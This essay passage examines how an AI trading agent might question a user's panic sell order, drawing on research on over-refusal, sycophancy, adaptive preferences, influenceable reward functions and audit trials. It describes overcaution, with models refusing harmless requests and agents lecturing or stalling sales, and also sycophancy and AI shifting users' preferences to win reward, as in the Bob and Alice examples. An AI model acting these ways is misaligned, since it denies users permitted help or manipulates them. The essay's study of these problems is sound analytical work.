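Models that were better at refusing the harmful requests generally also refused more of the harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that many of the models were reacting to how a request sounded rather than to what it would lead to. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may have a better balance.

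These tests have little direct bearing on the sell order. "Sell everything" doesn't sound like a request for a weapon, so a model is unlikely to refuse it for that reason. A trading agent is more likely to annoy people with unwanted advice, such as a paragraph on long-term investing before every sale. An agent that lectures and then sells would score as perfectly compliant on a refusal test.

An agent with the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found could behave the same way, raising doubts about selling but never about staying invested.

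### Whether reducing one error raises the other

If a developer only makes a model more or less willing to object, reducing one error will usually increase the other. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

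If a developer made these models half as likely to give way, regardless of who was right, they would avoid about 7 harmful changes in every 100 cases and lose about 22 helpful ones. The exact balance depends on how the experimenters disputed the answers, and real users might be wrong more often. Still, making a model less likely to give way across the board is a poor way to reduce sycophancy, because users often have information the model lacks.

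A model can make fewer errors of both kinds if it gets better at telling the cases apart. *FalseReject* (2025) offers some evidence from refusals. Its training examples show a model reasoning about the context of a sensitive-sounding request before answering. Models trained on them refused fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe overall.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI rewarded the model for giving the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety rules, instead of training it to either answer or refuse each request. OpenAI reports that the model became both safer and more helpful, with the clearest safety gains on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that some of the earlier trade-off came from allowing the model only to answer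 or refuse.

A trading agent that can only sell or block a sale has the same limitation. Letting it ask what the money is for helps only if its decision depends on the answer. A sycophantic model will accept any reason, including one it suggested itself, while an overcautious one will treat "I need it for a house on Friday" as further evidence of panic.

Developers therefore need to test for both errors together, ideally with pairs of conversations that differ only in the relevant fact. For example, the user has a deposit due on Friday in one conversation, and has misread £16,000 as £1,600 in the other. An agent that sells immediately in both is too agreeable, and one that argues against selling in both is too cautious, but each would do well on a test that included only one of the two conversations.

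## Checking whether a correction was right

The simplest way to check a correction is to ask the person later whether they are glad of it. Suppose the agent argues against the order to sell, and the user cancels it and thanks the agent a month later. That is some evidence that the agent was right, but the user may be grateful only because the fund rose, which nobody could have known at 11 pm. Or the correction may have changed what the user wants, so the agent helped create the approval it now treats as evidence. In Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings.

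### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour grapes* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects not to get them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

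A correction can have the same effect. Suppose the user needed money from the fund for a house deposit, the agent blocked the sale, and someone else bought the house. A month later the user says that the rooms were dark anyway and the money is better off in the fund. If the agent counted this as approval, it would be treating a reaction to the harm as proof that there was no harm.

Adapting preferences to what is available isn't always a mistake. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016) opens with the fable of the fox and the grapes as told by La Fontaine, who ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. Someone who has lost a house may be wise to stop longing for it. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which a person knows what is out of reach and deliberately adjusts their wants.

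Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks Elster never properly explains why adaptive preferences are worse than character planning. Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them, while character planning never depends on it. The problem can't just be that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't consciously decide to want food or sleep either.

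### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected total score.

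Their dynamic reward version, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*. This includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change *θ* as well as the world:

(state, *θ*, action) → (next state, next *θ*)

The model represents the frightened user and the calm user as two values of *θ*. The two users may score the same cancelled sale differently, and the model has no rule for which score to use.

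Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do so, even if he later becomes a believer, but if he did become one, he would want it always to do so, even if he later stopped believing. The same mathematics can describe a different example in which the influence seems desirable, so the formulas alone can't determine which Bob should decide.

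Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's view at the time. It loses 100 points on the first exposure but gains 100 on each later one, so by the third step it is 100 points ahead. It therefore always turns him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two possible mindsets and a one-way switch between them. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them. A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it.

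One way to measure an AI's influence is to compare a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This baseline can mislead with a trading agent, because an agent that does nothing when told to sell keeps the user invested. A fairer comparison is with a user who has no agent and sells by hand.

### Which self should judge

The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation an AI should maximise.

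| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, about that moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | The AI may win approval by any means |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything | Old preferences get locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
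| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change allowed in how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as one without biases | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

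Asking whether the user is glad afterwards means judging the correction by the final reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her fast-food habit. Alice is truly satisfied in the end, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

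Siding with the earlier self also has problems. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an agent that still enforced the note "Don't let me sell in a panic" after ten years might be acting on a preference that the person who wrote it no longer holds.

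Carroll and colleagues classify correcting for cognitive biases under privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with it if the designer picks the right version of the person, but theories of informed preference differ on which version that is.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. From those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Under this rule, a trading agent could probably tell a user that they had misread their balance, because the calm user and the frightened user would both want to know, but it couldn't delay the sale, because the frightened user wants it done now.

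All eight objectives either allow influence that people may not want or make the AI so cautious that it is of little use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between helping only where the benefit is unambiguous and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their very simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but do not show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows what every version of the person wants, whereas a trading agent would know much less.

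### Limiting how far an AI changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. The AI would aim to improve a person's wellbeing over time, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

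- Inner coherence: it keeps conflict between the layers below a set limit.
- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: it doesn't shift the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
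- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is what they want, the more it keeps their options open.

The second constraint relies on the final self, so it has the same weakness as asking whether the user is glad. The third and fourth partly compensate by limiting how the AI can obtain approval. Suppose a designer measures a preference as the chance that the user would sell in a 20% fall. Without the AI, that chance would stay at 40%. With the AI, it drops to 35%, 30% and 25% over three months, so the gaps are 5, 10 and 15 points. A cap of 10 points on the gap at any one time would rule out the third month's change, and so would a cap of 20 points on the sum of the gaps.

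However, these caps apply equally to an agent that teaches the user to plan for market falls and one that frightens them out of selling. Kanwal and Tran allow for different baselines, such as what a human tutor would achieve, and accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's preferences are already developing badly, as in addiction. They leave the limits, the baseline and the measurement methods for later research, and report no tests of the proposal. For now, the proposal is mainly useful as a list of things to measure besides approval.

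### When a prediction changes the choice

An agent can also influence people just by predicting what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

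The four studies had 1,305 participants in total. In the first, 41% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random generator. No AI actually predicted anything. Everyone who took only Box B gave up $1, which was a quarter of the $4 available if the box was full and all of the money if it was empty. This lowered average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on the supposed prediction.

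Naito and Shirado don't call taking only Box B irrational in itself, because some decision theorists think people should treat their own choice as evidence of what a good predictor has foreseen. With these payoffs, that reasoning favours doing so if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly too low for that reasoning to justify the choice, though individual estimates varied.

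The effect persisted after repeated failures. In the fourth study, some people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and 31% still took only Box B in the last round. The others had increasingly done what the AI predicted, and across the whole study the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, even though its predictions never changed.

A trading agent might similarly tell a user, "I expect you to regret this sale." If the user doesn't sell because the agent seems to know them, the agent may count this as another success. The experiment didn't test predictions of regret. The problem also isn't unique to AI, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions in imagined scenarios about jobs and phone plans. Still, a developer who wants to know how well an agent predicts people should score only predictions that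 those people haven't seen.

### Better checks than approval

One remedy is to get the person's judgement before the correction can affect it. On a calm day, the user could agree to let the agent question large sales and write down what would count as a good result, such as "I still have enough for a deposit." This consent shows that the user authorised this kind of influence, but not that the agent later used it well. The broker may also have shaped the consent, for example by ticking the consent box by default.

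The agent can apply Colburn's distinction by telling the user exactly what it did. It might write, "I showed you a fall that reversed within a year and left out one that took ten." If the user's approval then disappears, it depended on their not knowing. If it survives, the influence wasn't covert in this respect, but it may still have produced the approval. Bob the believer, for example, could learn exactly how the AI changed him and still be grateful.

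Asking again after a delay helps to distinguish lasting approval from relief or the passing effect of a persuasive conversation. But waiting also gives the user more time to adapt to a loss, and allows more time for market movements to influence their answer. The agent can reduce the market's influence by asking whether the decision was sensible given what the user knew at 11 pm, though people find it hard to set aside what happened next.

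A broker can also look at what users do, rather than what they say, by counting how many cancel a sale after a question and then sell anyway. If 50 users cancel and 20 of them sell within a week, the question probably only delayed those 20. A low count is harder to interpret, because users may have changed their minds for good or may have given up arguing. A later sale at a different price is also a new decision, which the user might have made anyway.

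An outside tester can check whether corrections favour the developer by sending the agent matched requests from invented customers. At 11 pm, one frightened customer wants to sell after a 20% fall, and one excited customer wants to invest a house deposit after a 20% rise. Suppose the agent questions 60 of 100 such sales but only 15 of 100 such purchases. If the broker earns fees on invested money, this pattern should worry a regulator. It wouldn't prove intent, and rash sales might be mistakes more often than rash purchases. The tester could then tell the agent that the broker charges per trade instead, and see whether the pattern changes. This test only detects bias towards the developer, so an agent that passes it could still be wrong about both customers.

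### A trial with 200 orders

None of these checks shows what would have happened without the correction. To learn that, the broker needs to choose at random which flagged orders the agent questions. For example, it could take 200 flagged orders from users who have agreed to a trial, and have the agent question the user before selling in 100 cases and carry out the other 100 orders at once. The broker should leave out anyone who has asked the agent not to let them sell in a panic, because selling at once would break that instruction.

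| | Questioned first | Executed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 100 | 100 |
| Users who regret the outcome a month later | 30 | 45 |

The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects it, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.068

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 15 points, or about 2 to 28 points. This supports the claim that questioning people first about flagged orders reduced reported regret in this trial. The best estimate is one fewer person with regrets for every seven questioned, but the true figure could be from one in four to one in 50. With 800 orders and the same percentages, the interval would be half as wide, at about 8 to 22 points.

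The comparison has to include all 100 questioned users, even those who still sold. Comparing only the people who cancelled with the people who sold would lose the benefit of random assignment, since those who cancelled may have been less sure from the start.

The trial can't rule out that the question changed how people felt rather than what they did. Suppose only five of the 100 questioned users cancelled. The question could then have prevented at most five regrets by stopping a sale, so the other ten would have to come from a change in feelings, from selling at slightly later prices or from chance. To test this, the broker could add a third group and ask its members the same question just after they sell. If regret fell as much in this group as in the first, the benefit wouldn't come from better decisions.

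The interval also doesn't account for differences between market falls. If all 200 orders came during one market fall and prices recovered within the month, people who sold would have more to regret. If prices had kept falling, the result might have reversed. A larger trial during the same fall wouldn't fix this, so the broker would need to repeat the trial in several falls. A month is also a short time to judge savings for a pension 25 years away.

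Missing answers could also change the result. Suppose ten of the questioned users had moved to another broker in annoyance, and the analyst counted them as having no regrets. If all ten did regret what happened, the difference would shrink to 5 points, with an interval from about −9 to 19, which includes zero.

Even a flawless trial gives only an average. It doesn't show which users the agent wrongly talked out of selling, and it counts a lost house and a mild disappointment as one regret each. It also doesn't show how often the detector's flags are right, because someone can regret a sound decision. The agent only asked a question, so the result isn't evidence for blocking sales.

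### Records and appeals

The broker can't run these checks without a record of each correction, which should include:

- the user's exact words, the time, and any standing instruction;
- the agent's estimate that the order was a mistake, and the facts behind it;
- everything the agent showed the user, and its reason for choosing that;
- what the user decided, any later reversal, and the price at each point;
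- the version of the model, the user's group in any trial, and what the broker stood to earn from each outcome.

The agent should write down its estimate and reasons before it knows the result, because otherwise it could adjust them to fit the result. Users should be able to read their own records. An auditor needs a sample of all users' records, including orders the agent left alone, because the auditor can't tell from corrections alone how often the agent missed a mistake. The records contain sensitive information about people's money and fears, so the broker should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

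A user who disagrees also needs a way to appeal. At 11 pm the appeal has to be fast, so the app could offer a button that places the order anyway, or a member of staff could release it before the market opens. Afterwards, someone whose pay doesn't depend on keeping money invested should review the decision and have the power to put things right. If the agent wrongly held £16,000 in the fund while it fell by 5%, the broker could pay the user £800.

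Compensation for the fall in price may not be enough if the user has also lost a house. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that when a decision made with AI goes wrong, those responsible should acknowledge and repair the loss of the alternatives it closed off. Ji has larger choices in mind, such as a career, but by the same reasoning the broker should count the lost house as part of the harm.

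Ji also warns that a decision can look like a person's own because they went along with it and didn't appeal, even though an AI had shaped which options seemed reasonable. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent's corrections are right. The user who has decided that the house was too dark won't appeal, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of corrections.
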